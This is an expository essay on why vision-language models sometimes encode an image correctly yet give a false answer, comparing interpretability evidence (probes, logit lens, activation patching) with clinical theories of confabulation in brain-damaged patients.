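# When multimodal models encode an image correctly but give a confabulated account of it

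## The question, and how a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video, which it converts into vectors and processes alongside words. Suppose a user shows a VLM a photograph of a junction with a red traffic light and asks what colour the light is, and the model answers "green". *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case because the answer alone cannot show what went wrong. The model's internal vectors may not have encoded red (a representation failure), or they may have encoded it clearly enough for a simple classifier to detect, but the steps that produced the answer did not use it (a utilisation failure). A better image encoder might fix a representation failure but would do little for a utilisation failure.

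Researchers use *hallucination* for any output that conflicts with the visual input, whatever the cause. *Confabulation*, a narrower term from neurology, means a false or unfounded account that a person gives without intending to deceive and without knowing that it is unfounded. A model that encodes a light as red but describes it as green in fluent detail behaves like a confabulating patient, although for a model the word can describe only behaviour. How often does a VLM hold correct information about an image but still give a false account of it? Where between the image and the answer does it lose that information? Do clinical theories of confabulation help to classify such errors?

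### From the image to the first word of the answer

Most VLMs join a vision encoder to a text language model through a small connector. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant design. Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models, is a typical example, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its parts. The vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for the patch with the lit lamp also carries some information about the pole and the street around it. The connector, a two-layer network, then merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the vectors that represent words.

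Detail can already be lost at this stage. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, turns an image into 256 visual tokens (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). If those tokens divide the picture into a 16 × 16 grid, a traffic light one twentieth as wide as the picture can fit within one column.

The visual tokens now join the words of the prompt in one long sequence, and the sequence passes through the layers of the language model, often several dozen of them. At every layer each position in the sequence has a hidden state, the vector that the model holds for that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of a layer as a sum:

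new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query vector, and every position it can attend to supplies a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on its value, and the weights add up to one. The word "light" in a question can thus draw in content from the visual tokens that cover the light. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then transforms each position separately. Because layers add to the state rather than replace it, a fact that an early layer wrote can remain in the state to the end even if no later step uses it.

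The question usually comes at the end of the prompt, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last position. Any information that affects that word must therefore reach this hidden state by the final layer. The output head, a large matrix, turns the state into a score, or logit, for every entry in the model's vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model outputs the most likely entry or samples one according to those probabilities. If "green" scores 6.1, "red" scores 5.8 and everything else scores far lower, "green" has a probability of about 57% and "red" about 43%. If the model always outputs the most likely word, the user sees only "green".

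In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three VLMs yes/no questions, such as whether an image contained a blue sphere, and trained classifiers to recover facts about the image from the vectors used to produce the first word of the answer. Classifiers trained on the hidden states at the best layer recovered nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects the question didn't mention, though the target's location was harder to recover. The two logits for "yes" and "no" held mainly information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Classifiers trained on a larger set of logits could also recover facts about the sphere that the question didn't mention, such as its material and size. So the hidden state that produces a one-word answer, right or wrong, can contain a lot of correct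 detail about the image.

Some current models depart from this design. Qwen3-VL adds features from three levels of its vision encoder directly to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, so image information does not enter only through the visual tokens at the input. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model. An encoding stage still seems to form, though without a sharp boundary. Harwath and colleagues gave this model the same photographs with different captions and found that the image vectors hardly changed up to layer 12, then diverged quickly. When they ran text, image and sound through the early layers separately and joined them only afterwards, the model did as well on questions that need all three as when it processed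 them together from the start.

### Why visual tokens cannot depend on a later question

A language model of this kind writes from left to right, and a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the image comes before the question, the visual tokens can draw only on one another and on any system message that precedes them, so their states contain no information about the question at any layer. These states are the same whether the question is "What colour is the light?" or "How many cars are there?" They also stay fixed while the model writes, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) points out, so the model does not re-encode the image partway through its answer. The model can therefore select the parts of the image relevant to the question only at the question tokens or later.

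Gemma 3 relaxes the causal mask so that image tokens can attend to each other in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-VL by comparing patch states with those for the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and the small difference came from the system message at the front. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. Putting the question first lets it inform the image encoding, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored lower that way. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of related questions only if every answer is right, it scored 27.0% with the question first and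 35.1% with the question last.

Some models are designed to let image tokens attend to the question. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a Google model with full attention across image and prompt, and reports that this worked clearly better than masking. T5Gemma 2 also allows it, because it reads the whole prompt through a two-way encoder. This difference affects what an experiment can prove. If a researcher finds "red" in PaliGemma's visual tokens, the wording of the question could have put it there, which is impossible in a model whose visual tokens precede the question and cannot attend to it.

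### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

The methods below require access to a model's internal vectors, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models such as Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma. Outside researchers can't easily tell how far this evidence applies to the strongest commercial systems.

A linear probe is a small classifier that extracts one fact from a model's hidden states. To build one for the colour of traffic lights, a researcher takes the states for a thousand photographs, half of red lights and half of green, and fits one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum is positive for red and negative for green. With weights (1, −2), a toy state (3, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the probe classifies the light as red. If the probe also works on new photographs, colour is decodable from the states. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show the model uses colour. The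 probe may even have learned position instead of colour, since the red lamp usually sits at the top of the housing. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels. An accuracy of 95% on real labels means much more if random labels give 55% than if they give 90%. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the fact is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

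*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example of how information can be decodable from a model without being used in its answer. The correct label Z is 0 or 1. The model gives label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. It therefore always picks label 0, even though anyone who sees label 1's score can work out Z exactly.

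The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the output head to a hidden state from an earlier layer, or to a visual token, as if the model were about to produce a word from that state. The result is a word from the model's own vocabulary, such as "red" for the patch over the lamp. In Qwen3-VL, Abhinandan and colleagues got "striped" from patches of a cat and "foliage" from a plant. Results are often poorer. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that in a small Qwen model, only 6.5% of visual tokens, on average, decoded to the correct object class at the best layer. A patch that decodes to nothing meaningful may still contain information about the image. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes patches that decoded to commas, "a" and "in", but decoded to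 words like "bench" and "refrigerator" after the removal of a component that the paper attributes to text.

An attention map shows where attention weights fall on an image. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) makes one by taking the weights from one text token to all visual tokens, arranging them in the image grid and enlarging the grid to cover the image. On a 2 × 2 grid, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would make the top left quarter brightest. These maps are easy to read too much into. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that attention weights track causal importance only weakly, and S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the visual tokens that most influence an answer often lie outside the target region.

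Blocking attention between tokens gives better evidence of how a model uses an image than inspecting attention weights does. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked all direct attention from the answer position to the image, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points if the question came before the image but did not change if it came after. The likely reason is that question tokens after the image have already attended to it and can pass its content along, so a map of the answer position's own attention would miss the indirect route that the answer relies on.

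Activation replacement, or patching, tests whether a particular hidden state affects the answer. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on a photograph with a red light and saves one hidden state, then runs it on a matching photograph with a green light, replacing the corresponding state with the saved one. The researcher then measures how far the logit of "red" minus the logit of "green" moves. If the difference is +4 in the red run, −4 in the green run and +2 after the swap, the replacement has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%, which shows that the state carries information the model uses. A swap with no effect is weaker evidence, because other layers or positions may hold the same information.

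Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's hidden states while it generates. For example, a researcher can subtract the average state for green lights from the average state for red ones, add a multiple of the result to a new state, and check whether answers shift toward "red". A shift shows that the direction can change the answer, but not that the unaltered model relied on it. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that works may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept.

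AUROC measures how well a classifier separates two classes. It is the chance that a randomly picked positive case scores higher than a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers warning scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't account for how common each class is. If 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the right ones will flag 99 right answers along with the nine wrong ones.

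### Three things "interpretation" can mean

When a model misinterprets a traffic light in a photograph, the error may lie in its answer, in the scene it assumes or in the reasons it gives. The question of confabulation covers all three. If the model answers "green", anyone can check that against the photograph.

The presupposed scene is the situation that the output assumes. If a model is asked whether the waiting car may go and replies "yes, the way is clear", it has treated the light as green without naming a colour. In an extreme case, a model describes a picture that nobody supplied. Every detail may be plausible even though the assumed situation does not exist, so checking single details would not expose the error. Follow-up questions can expose it, as can removing the image to see whether the description changes.

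Reasons are harder to test. A model that answers "green" may add that the bottom lamp is lit, which the photograph shows is false. But a model that answers "red" and explains that the top lamp is lit could be right about both and still have based its answer on something else, perhaps the row of stopped cars. The only way to find out is to intervene, by covering the cars or the lamp and seeing which change alters the answer.

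## Clinical theories of confabulation

A single patient can give a false answer, assume a false situation and invent reasons for both. Moscovitch's 1995 book chapter *Confabulation* includes an interview with one such patient, HW, aged 61. A brain haemorrhage and surgery near a small artery at the base of the frontal lobes had extensively damaged both of his frontal lobes but left his temporal lobes intact. HW said he had been married for about four months. He also said he had four children, the eldest 32 and the youngest 22, which was nearly right, and he laughed at the arithmetic. He then explained that he and his wife had adopted them, two before the wedding and two since. When the interviewer said that his records showed a marriage of more than 30 years, HW found this very strange but still maintained that he had been married for four months.

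Moscovitch calls this "honest lying". HW's claim of a four-month marriage is a *primary* confabulation, a sincere answer to a simple question. The adoption story is a *secondary* one, which he produced to reconcile that answer with something he still knew. A theory may explain only one of these types.

Most confabulations contain real information in the wrong context. HW once mistook Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after they had talked about a friend of HW's who sold insurance. Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman in hospital who was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, although her child was by then over 30. Such beliefs often persist despite contrary evidence. Another of Schnider's patients, who was in Berne, conceded that the view from his window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

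Confabulation also occurs outside memory disorders. Moscovitch mentions patients with cortical blindness who insist they can see and describe a person who is not there, and patients with aphasia who define nonsense words. Psychologists also use the word for the reasons split-brain patients invent for their actions. The theories below, though, are mostly about memory.

### Four forms

Clinicians have long divided confabulation into provoked and spontaneous, but they use "provoked" in different ways. For some it covers any false reply to a question, while Schnider's group in Geneva used it for errors in memory tests. Schnider later proposed four forms, which Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, examined in 29 patients with amnesia:

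- Intrusions are false words or details that slip in when someone recalls a list or a story in a test. These are the "simple provoked" confabulations of the Geneva group.
- Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, usually in reply to a question. Clinicians report this form most often.
- Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical or impossible stories, which occur in severe psychosis, dementia and acute confusion. One man in the study, whose brain had lacked oxygen after a cardiac arrest, said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy.
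- Behaviourally spontaneous confabulations are false beliefs that patients act on, at least now and then. These patients are also disoriented: they are wrong about the date, the place or why they are there.

Ten of the 29 patients had behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Five of them repeatedly tried to leave the unit to go to work. Another wanted to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

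A patient can have one form of confabulation without another. One man in the study produced 20 intrusions in a word-list test, where healthy people average about one, yet he answered 17 of 20 orientation questions correctly and did not act on false beliefs. Another man, with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome (brain damage from a lack of thiamine, common in alcoholism), produced no intrusions but scored 9 out of 20 on orientation and acted on his confabulations. So a theory that explains errors on a word list may do little to explain the case of the woman with the baby.

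### Gap-filling

The oldest theory holds that a patient who tries and fails to remember something invents an answer to avoid embarrassment or to oblige the person asking. It predicts that patients will confabulate whenever a memory is missing.

Schnider's group tested whether confabulation fills gaps in memory by asking about things that do not exist, with questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premola?" and "What is a waterknube?" Nobody can have a memory of these, so everybody has a gap. Confabulating patients were no more likely to offer an answer than other amnesic patients. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites the same result for questions about real things that almost nobody could answer, such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. Confabulators tend to say "I don't know",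 as healthy people do.

Individual scores in the study by Nahum and colleagues are a little less clear-cut. Seven of the ten behaviourally spontaneous confabulators answered 15 questions about non-existent people, places and words. Four of the seven invented nothing, and the other three invented one, two and four answers. Among the other amnesic patients, the man with the helicopter story invented five answers, and only one of the remaining 17 invented any. These numbers are too small to rule out some extra tendency to fill gaps among the confabulators. But a general urge to fill gaps can't explain the four who confabulated in conversation and acted on it, yet invented nothing when they could not have known the answer.

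One of Moscovitch's patients could say where well-known Toronto landmarks were and admitted that he did not know unfamiliar places. However, he confabulated about places that he recognised but knew less well. This suggests that confabulation requires some memory, and that patients who remember nothing about a subject more often say nothing. Moscovitch found that omission was the most common error in these patients.

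*Confabulations (II)*, a review of explanatory models, calls the gap-filling theory outdated. That seems right for primary and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation but too strong for other kinds. HW's adoption story looks like an attempt to fill a gap, and Nahum and colleagues found that patients who filled more gaps also produced more momentary confabulations.

Fotopoulou and colleagues developed a related proposal that wishes shape what patients confabulate. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* traces the idea to the observation that false memories are often more pleasant than the patient's real situation. Counterexamples include the man arranging two funerals. Wishes may still affect the content of a confabulation when something else allows the confabulation to occur.

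### Strategic retrieval

Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of remembering. In *associative retrieval*, a cue brings a memory to mind more or less automatically, as when someone asks where Paris is. Answering "When were you last in Paris?" usually takes *strategic retrieval*, which is more effortful. A person has to work out which cues would help (a job at the time, a travelling companion), search with them, and check whether what comes back fits the question and everything else they know. If it doesn't, they search again. Moscovitch argues that confabulation occurs when strategic retrieval breaks down.

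The breakdown can produce two kinds of error. If a patient cannot specify a useful cue or organise a search, the patient recalls nothing and gives no answer. If a poor search or a stray association brings back the wrong memory and the patient fails to check it, the patient states it as fact. Damage to the memory store produces more faulty memories for an already weak check to catch, so Moscovitch expects confabulation to be worst in whichever kind of memory is also damaged.

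Search and checking can fail separately. Most confabulators recall a list very badly without cues but recognise its items fairly well, since each item in a recognition test serves as its own cue. Delbecq-Derouesné and colleagues described a patient with the reverse pattern. He recalled a normal number of items, along with many false ones, but in recognition tests he accepted many items he had never studied. Moscovitch's explanation, which he admits came after the fact, is that this patient could still search his memory but no longer check the results.

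Later versions of the theory, from Gilboa, Moscovitch and others, split the checking into stages. The first is a *feeling of rightness*, a rapid, preconscious sense that a memory fits. A slower, conscious *editor* then compares the memory with other knowledge. For example, a man with a 32-year-old son is unlikely to have married only four months ago. Finally, a control process determines whether the person acts on the memory or withholds it. In HW's case, "four months" presumably felt right at once. His laughter suggests that he noticed the contradiction when it came up, but he explained it away and kept the belief.

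On this account, failures of these three processes set confabulators apart. Confabulation also requires a faulty memory, confusion about context and trouble generating cues, but other patients have these problems too. Habits, familiar scripts and a bias toward pleasant memories affect what a patient confabulates and how often, but confabulation can occur without them.

The feeling of rightness could explain why patients are so sure of their confabulations. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes "great feelings of rightness" as a regular feature of confabulated memories. Moscovitch points to experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat on a similar signal, the feeling of knowing, which is a person's sense that they would recognise an answer they can't recall. In healthy people, this feeling grew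 with the amount of partial information that came to mind, whether or not it was correct, so wrong information can produce a strong sense of knowing even when memory is undamaged.

### Patient studies of retrieval and monitoring

If the fault lies in strategic retrieval, it should affect general knowledge as well as personal memories, provided the questions are equally demanding. Moscovitch tested this by giving participants a cue word, such as "letter" or "battle", and asking them to describe in detail either an event from their own life or a historical event from before their birth. Without prompting, confabulating patients averaged 12.2 out of 36 on the personal version, compared with 24.7 for other amnesic patients and 19.9 for healthy adults. The averages on the historical version were 6.0, 21.6 and 24.0, respectively.

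The confabulators also averaged 9.0 confabulations on the personal version and 11.5 on the historical one, against 1.2 and 3.6 for the other amnesic patients. Given the word "assassination", one of them described a contest between David and Goliath, involving Jesus, to see whether a rifle or a slingshot shot straighter, in which Goliath died by accident. But the groups were tiny. Moscovitch tested four confabulators, and only two of them have scores on the historical version.

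In 2006 Gilboa, Alain and colleagues published a larger test of the theory, *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations*. They sorted patients by whether they acted on false beliefs, and asked them to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Nahum and colleagues report that the confabulating patients got more of the details wrong. These patients also did badly at distinguishing pictures they had seen earlier from very similar ones, and on the recognition task that Schnider's group had developed. The errors in the stories are the most telling result, because the stories were not about the patients' own lives, so confusion about their own past could not by itself have produced those errors.

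Retelling a story still requires patients to search for the details, so a poor search could account for their mistakes. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reduced that demand by giving people complete statements to verify. The study used an illusion that works on almost everyone. Many people accept the statement that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, even though they know it was Noah. The researchers varied how close the wrong word was in meaning to the right one, from close matches such as Moses to unrelated words.

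Related substitutes fooled all three groups more than unrelated ones did. Both confabulators and patients who did not confabulate did worse than healthy people with related words, but only the confabulators accepted unrelated words unusually often. The paper interprets this with a two-process model of monitoring, which fits the result. Telling Moses from Noah takes a careful comparison, which several kinds of brain damage could impair. An unrelated name should feel wrong immediately, so accepting it suggests that the fast check has failed as well. This is better evidence for a fault in monitoring than the story task provides, because the patients did not have to find the correct answer themselves.

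### Reality filtering

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) addresses a different question: why patients do not sense that a memory no longer applies. The woman with the baby had retrieved a real memory, and decades earlier it would have been a good guide to what she should do next. The paper proposes that something in the present, such as the time of day, activates many associated memories. On this account, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets, normally signals when one of these memories has no bearing on the present, and activity that would support it drops. When the signal fails, the old memory feels as current as anything else, and the patient acts on it.

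To test this, the Geneva group needed a task in which a memory could be genuine but irrelevant. They used a continuous recognition task with two runs:

1. In the first run a person sees a long series of pictures, some of which appear more than once, and says "yes" to each repeat. Familiarity is enough here, because any picture that looks familiar must have appeared already.
2. In the second run the same pictures return in a different order. The person must forget the first run and say "yes" only to pictures that repeat within the second.

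Suppose a picture of a boat appears early in the second run. It looks familiar because the person saw it in the first run, but the right answer is "no". When the boat appears again later in the run, the right answer is "yes". The boat is familiar both times, so the person has to sense whether the memory belongs to this run or the last one. Healthy people find this surprisingly easy and respond about as fast as in the first run.

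In the group's 1996 study, the second run came an hour after the first. Healthy people and non-confabulating amnesic patients did about as well as before, while the spontaneous confabulators did much worse. Every confabulator showed a larger rise in false "yes" responses than any other participant. Such a clean separation is rare in studies of brain-damaged patients. The first run did not produce it, because both groups of patients had difficulty learning new pictures.

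Another possible explanation was that new pictures made too weak an impression on confabulators, so old memories dominated. A 1999 study compared the two explanations using four runs separated by gaps of 1, 5 and 30 minutes. Each run had 28 repeats to detect and 52 first appearances to reject. Weak new memories would mean fewer correct detections, whereas a failure to suppress old ones would mean more false positives with each successive run. Confabulators and other amnesic patients detected similar numbers of repeats, both below normal. Only the confabulators' false positives rose steeply from run to run, even after the 30-minute gap.

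The group also followed eight spontaneous confabulators for five years. Seven stopped confabulating, and performance on the second run returned to normal only in those who did. No other test of memory or executive function (planning, inhibition and similar abilities) tracked recovery as reliably. The sample is small, but following the same people over time rules out many of the differences between patients that can confound group comparisons.

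Brain recordings suggest that the filter works very early. When healthy people correctly rejected a picture they knew only from the previous run, their frontal brain activity at 200 to 300 milliseconds differed from their response to all other pictures. Signals linked to recognition came later, at around 400 to 600 milliseconds. If that order is right, the filter accepts or rejects a memory before the person knows what it is. Schnider uses this to explain why arguing with the patients has so little effect, since a belief already seems to be about the present by the time they can reflect on it.

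Schnider links the filter to *extinction*, the ability to stop responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. Monkeys with damage to the same region keep responding. In one test, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Reality-confusing patients learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when it changed. Dopamine, which carries reward signals, also affects the filter. Healthy people made more false positives on a hard version of the picture task after taking L-DOPA, which the body converts to dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

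### Temporal consciousness

Gianfranco Dalla Barba's theory is also about time, but it places the fault in awareness. In his account, remembering something means being aware of it as part of one's own past, and planning something means being aware of it as part of one's future. He calls this awareness *temporal consciousness* and separates it from *knowing consciousness*, the awareness of an impersonal fact or meaning. According to the theory, temporal consciousness still operates in people who confabulate but is distorted, so they mistake habits and old events for things they did yesterday or plan to do tomorrow.

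The main evidence comes from single cases. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes TA, who developed chronic amnesia and confabulation after an aneurysm burst. TA confabulated about personal events, the present date and place, and the personal future, but not in response to questions about impersonal knowledge. The theory predicts this pattern, whereas the gap-filling account does not.

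### Where the theories disagree

Dalla Barba reported that some patients confabulate only about their own lives, which seems to count against a general failure of retrieval as the explanation. Moscovitch replied that the questions about personal memory were harder than those about general knowledge. At least 12 of Dalla Barba's 15 personal questions involved time, compared with three of the general knowledge questions, and more than half of the latter could be answered with a word or a sentence. Moscovitch tried to make the difficulty more equal with his cue-word test. The 2006 and 2010 studies also support him, since they found that some confabulators make errors about impersonal facts. But strategic retrieval can explain patients like TA only if the factual questions TA was asked needed little search, which would have to be measured separately.

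Schnider objects that if confabulation came from a failure of controlled retrieval, confabulators should do worse than other patients on tests of executive function. They often do in mixed groups of brain-damaged patients, but more severe damage could cause both problems. When the Geneva group compared confabulators with patients whose amnesia was equally severe, executive tests did not distinguish them. Moscovitch had already argued that standard frontal tests mostly measure the function of the outer side of the frontal lobes, whereas confabulation involves the lower middle part, so a confabulator could pass them all. This defence is anatomically reasonable, but it leaves the theory relying on memory tests that its supporters regard as strategic, which makes the theory harder to refute.

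Both Schnider and Gilboa and Moscovitch propose a fast, preconscious check on memories. Schnider argues against theories that rely on effortful monitoring because a slow, conscious process could not explain an effect at 200 to 300 milliseconds. This objection does not rule out the feeling of rightness, which is also fast and preconscious. The two sides still disagree about what the early check tests. Gilboa and Moscovitch hold that it tests whether a memory is right for the purpose, while Schnider holds that it tests whether the memory applies to the present. Schnider's group found that spotting a merely similar picture and rejecting one from an earlier run both changed brain activity at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but in opposite directions. This is good evidence that healthy brains perform two separate checks, though it does not show which of them has failed in a given patient.

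The two sides also have conflicting results from the same task. In Schnider's studies, the task separated confabulators from other amnesic patients almost perfectly. Schnider accepts that it may predict poorly when researchers select patients by a single cause of damage, regardless of how severe their deficits are, and cites the 2006 study by Gilboa and colleagues as an example. Supporters of strategic retrieval conclude that confusion about context is common after such damage and that confabulation also requires a monitoring failure. Schnider replies that some patients may have both faults. Giving both tasks to a large group of patients with equally severe amnesia and a single cause of damage could settle much of this disagreement.

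The location of brain damage can't settle which theory is right, because both implicate roughly the same area. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, links confabulation most strongly to the rear part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle of the frontal lobes. But damage there is not enough on its own. Schnider notes that only a minority of people with a typical lesion develop lasting reality confusion, and that nobody knows why.

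Schnider considers Dalla Barba's theory compatible with reality filtering but complains that it came without an experiment to test it. They disagree about the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. Dalla Barba and La Corte argued that very severe amnesia with extensive hippocampal damage protects against confabulation. Schnider denies this and cites patients who confabulate despite extreme hippocampal damage.

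The theories conflict less once the forms of confabulation are distinguished. Schnider uses reality filtering to explain only the behaviourally spontaneous form, and says that most patients with momentary confabulations have a working filter. Nahum and colleagues linked momentary confabulation to poor mental flexibility, gap-filling and one of their two measures of reality filtering. The strategic retrieval theory explains a wider range of confabulations, including false statements about history and fairy tales, but is less specific about why a patient would act on a confabulation, for example by leaving for work.

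### Veridical confabulation

Many definitions of confabulation require the statement to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a philosophical paper on memory, argues against this requirement because the same faulty process can produce a true statement as easily as a false one. The paper calls the true kind *veridical confabulation*. One patient in the study by Nahum and colleagues repeatedly prepared for dinner guests whom she wrongly expected. If friends had visited that evening, her belief would have been true, but she would have had no better reason for holding it.

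*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* makes a similar case for intrusions and momentary confabulations, which are often plausible and sometimes correct. Reality filtering provides a mechanism, because if every memory that comes to mind feels current, some will be current. Schnider observes that these patients' behaviour agrees with reality only some of the time. It is hard to tell which of HW's accurate statements were confabulated. In one interview he gave his sons' ages almost correctly but got the length of his marriage wrong by decades. He may have retrieved the ages properly, or the same unreliable process may have produced both answers.

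Schnider's picture task shows how a researcher can tell the difference. In the second run, a patient who cannot filter out the first run may correctly say "yes" when the boat appears for the second time, as a healthy person would. The fault shows only when the patient also says "yes" to the boat's first appearance in that run.

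## What each clinical theory predicts about a model

A clinical theory can help to sort a VLM's errors only if results from the model could count against it. The table therefore restates the theories as claims about a model that an experiment could refute. Schnider's picture task was such a test of reality filtering in patients. The theory would have lost its main support if confabulating patients had rejected the boat on its first appearance in the second run as reliably as other amnesic patients did. Strategic retrieval has two rows because patients can lose search and checking separately. The table omits Dalla Barba's theory because it concerns people's awareness of their own past and future, and a VLM answering a question about a photograph has nothing comparable.

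| Theory | What fails in the patient | Counterpart in a model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | A memory is missing, and the patient invents one | The image lacks the evidence, or the model never encoded it, and the model answers anyway | False answers cluster where evidence is missing, and probes find no trace of the right answer |
| Strategic retrieval: search | The patient cannot set up a useful cue | The visual tokens hold the evidence, but the question does not draw it out | A better cue recovers the right answer, and does so more often when the evidence is encoded than when it is not |
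| Strategic retrieval: monitoring | The patient does not check what comes to mind | A wrong candidate answer passes unchecked | Either no internal signal separates wrong candidates from right ones, or a signal exists and strengthening it leads to corrections or abstentions |
| Reality filtering | The brain does not suppress a memory that has no bearing on the present | The model does not suppress a strong expectation that has no bearing on this image | Errors match the expected answer and become rarer when the expectation is weaker, even if the visual evidence stays the same |

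A fair test of search needs a cue that does not give the answer away, such as a box drawn around an object rather than the name of its colour. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used a borderline cue, an unedited reference image next to the edited one, which often helped with counts but did not eliminate answers based on expectation. The comparison in the table's search row also matters. When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object in question, they corrected errors at twice the rate where their probe had found the evidence as where it had not. Equal rates would have suggested that the extra attention helped for some other reason.

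A model may lack monitoring, or it may have monitoring that it doesn't use. The monitoring row contains both claims, and an experimenter has to choose one in advance, since together they would fit almost any result. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the first claim, arguing that language models lack intrinsic monitoring, apart from rudimentary forms in advanced models. The second claim has a clinical parallel. Triviño and colleagues found that patients confabulated less after three weeks of treatment and felt unsure of the few confabulations that remained. Because recovery was so fast, they argue that the injury had not destroyed the checking processes and that patients had not been using them. Similarly, *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports that guided prompts brought out abstentions that the models rarely produced on their own.

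### A three-legged ostrich

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals and asked VLMs to count the legs. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of ordinary and altered images of this kind, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with three legs. Suppose a model sees the three-legged ostrich, is asked "How many legs does this animal have?" and answers "two".

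Suppose a model says that a three-legged ostrich in a picture has two legs. The gap-filling account predicts that the visual tokens don't contain the third leg, perhaps because it overlapped another leg. The model has encoded an ostrich but no leg count, so it gives the usual two. The failed-search account predicts that the visual tokens do contain three legs, but the model retrieved the kind of animal in response to the question and not the count, which never reached the position that produces the answer.

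If monitoring failed, the model produced "two" as a candidate and no later step checked it against the picture. If filtering failed, both counts reached the answer position and the model did not suppress "two", which is true of ostriches in general but not of this one. Schnider suggests that filtering is hardest for the brain when the present closely resembles the past, because the filter's electrical signal was more distinct for pictures identical to earlier ones than for similar ones. An ostrich with one extra leg is comparable because almost everything else in the picture supports the usual answer.

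All four accounts predict the answer "two". Vo and colleagues measure a *bias rate*, the share of answers that match the expected one. A high rate cannot distinguish between the accounts, because a model can give the expected answer either when it lacks evidence or when its expectation overrides the evidence.

The best first test is a probe for the number of legs, applied to the visual tokens. If it works on other animals but finds no third leg on this one, gap-filling becomes more likely. If it finds three legs, the next test is whether "three" appears at the last position of the prompt, layer by layer. Zhou and colleagues did this with a separate probe for each layer, which gave a probability to every count from one to nine. If "three" never appears there, the fault is in search. If "three" is the most probable count in the middle layers but "two" becomes more probable later, as happened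 in many of the failures they studied, filtering is the better description. Activation replacement can then show whether copying the middle-layer state into a run on the ordinary ostrich moves the answer toward "three".

Filtering also predicts that a model should correctly count the three equally visible legs of an invented creature, because the model has no strong expectation about the creature's legs. If it still answers "two", it may simply be bad at counting.

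Monitoring is harder to isolate. The ordinary ostrich is a control because "two" is the correct answer there, but a probe that distinguishes the two runs may only be detecting the number of legs. A researcher could instead train a probe on wrong answers about another subject, such as colours, and test it on the ostriches. If it still picked out the wrong "two", the model would have a more general error signal. Steering along the probe's direction would then show whether strengthening that signal makes the model correct itself or abstain.

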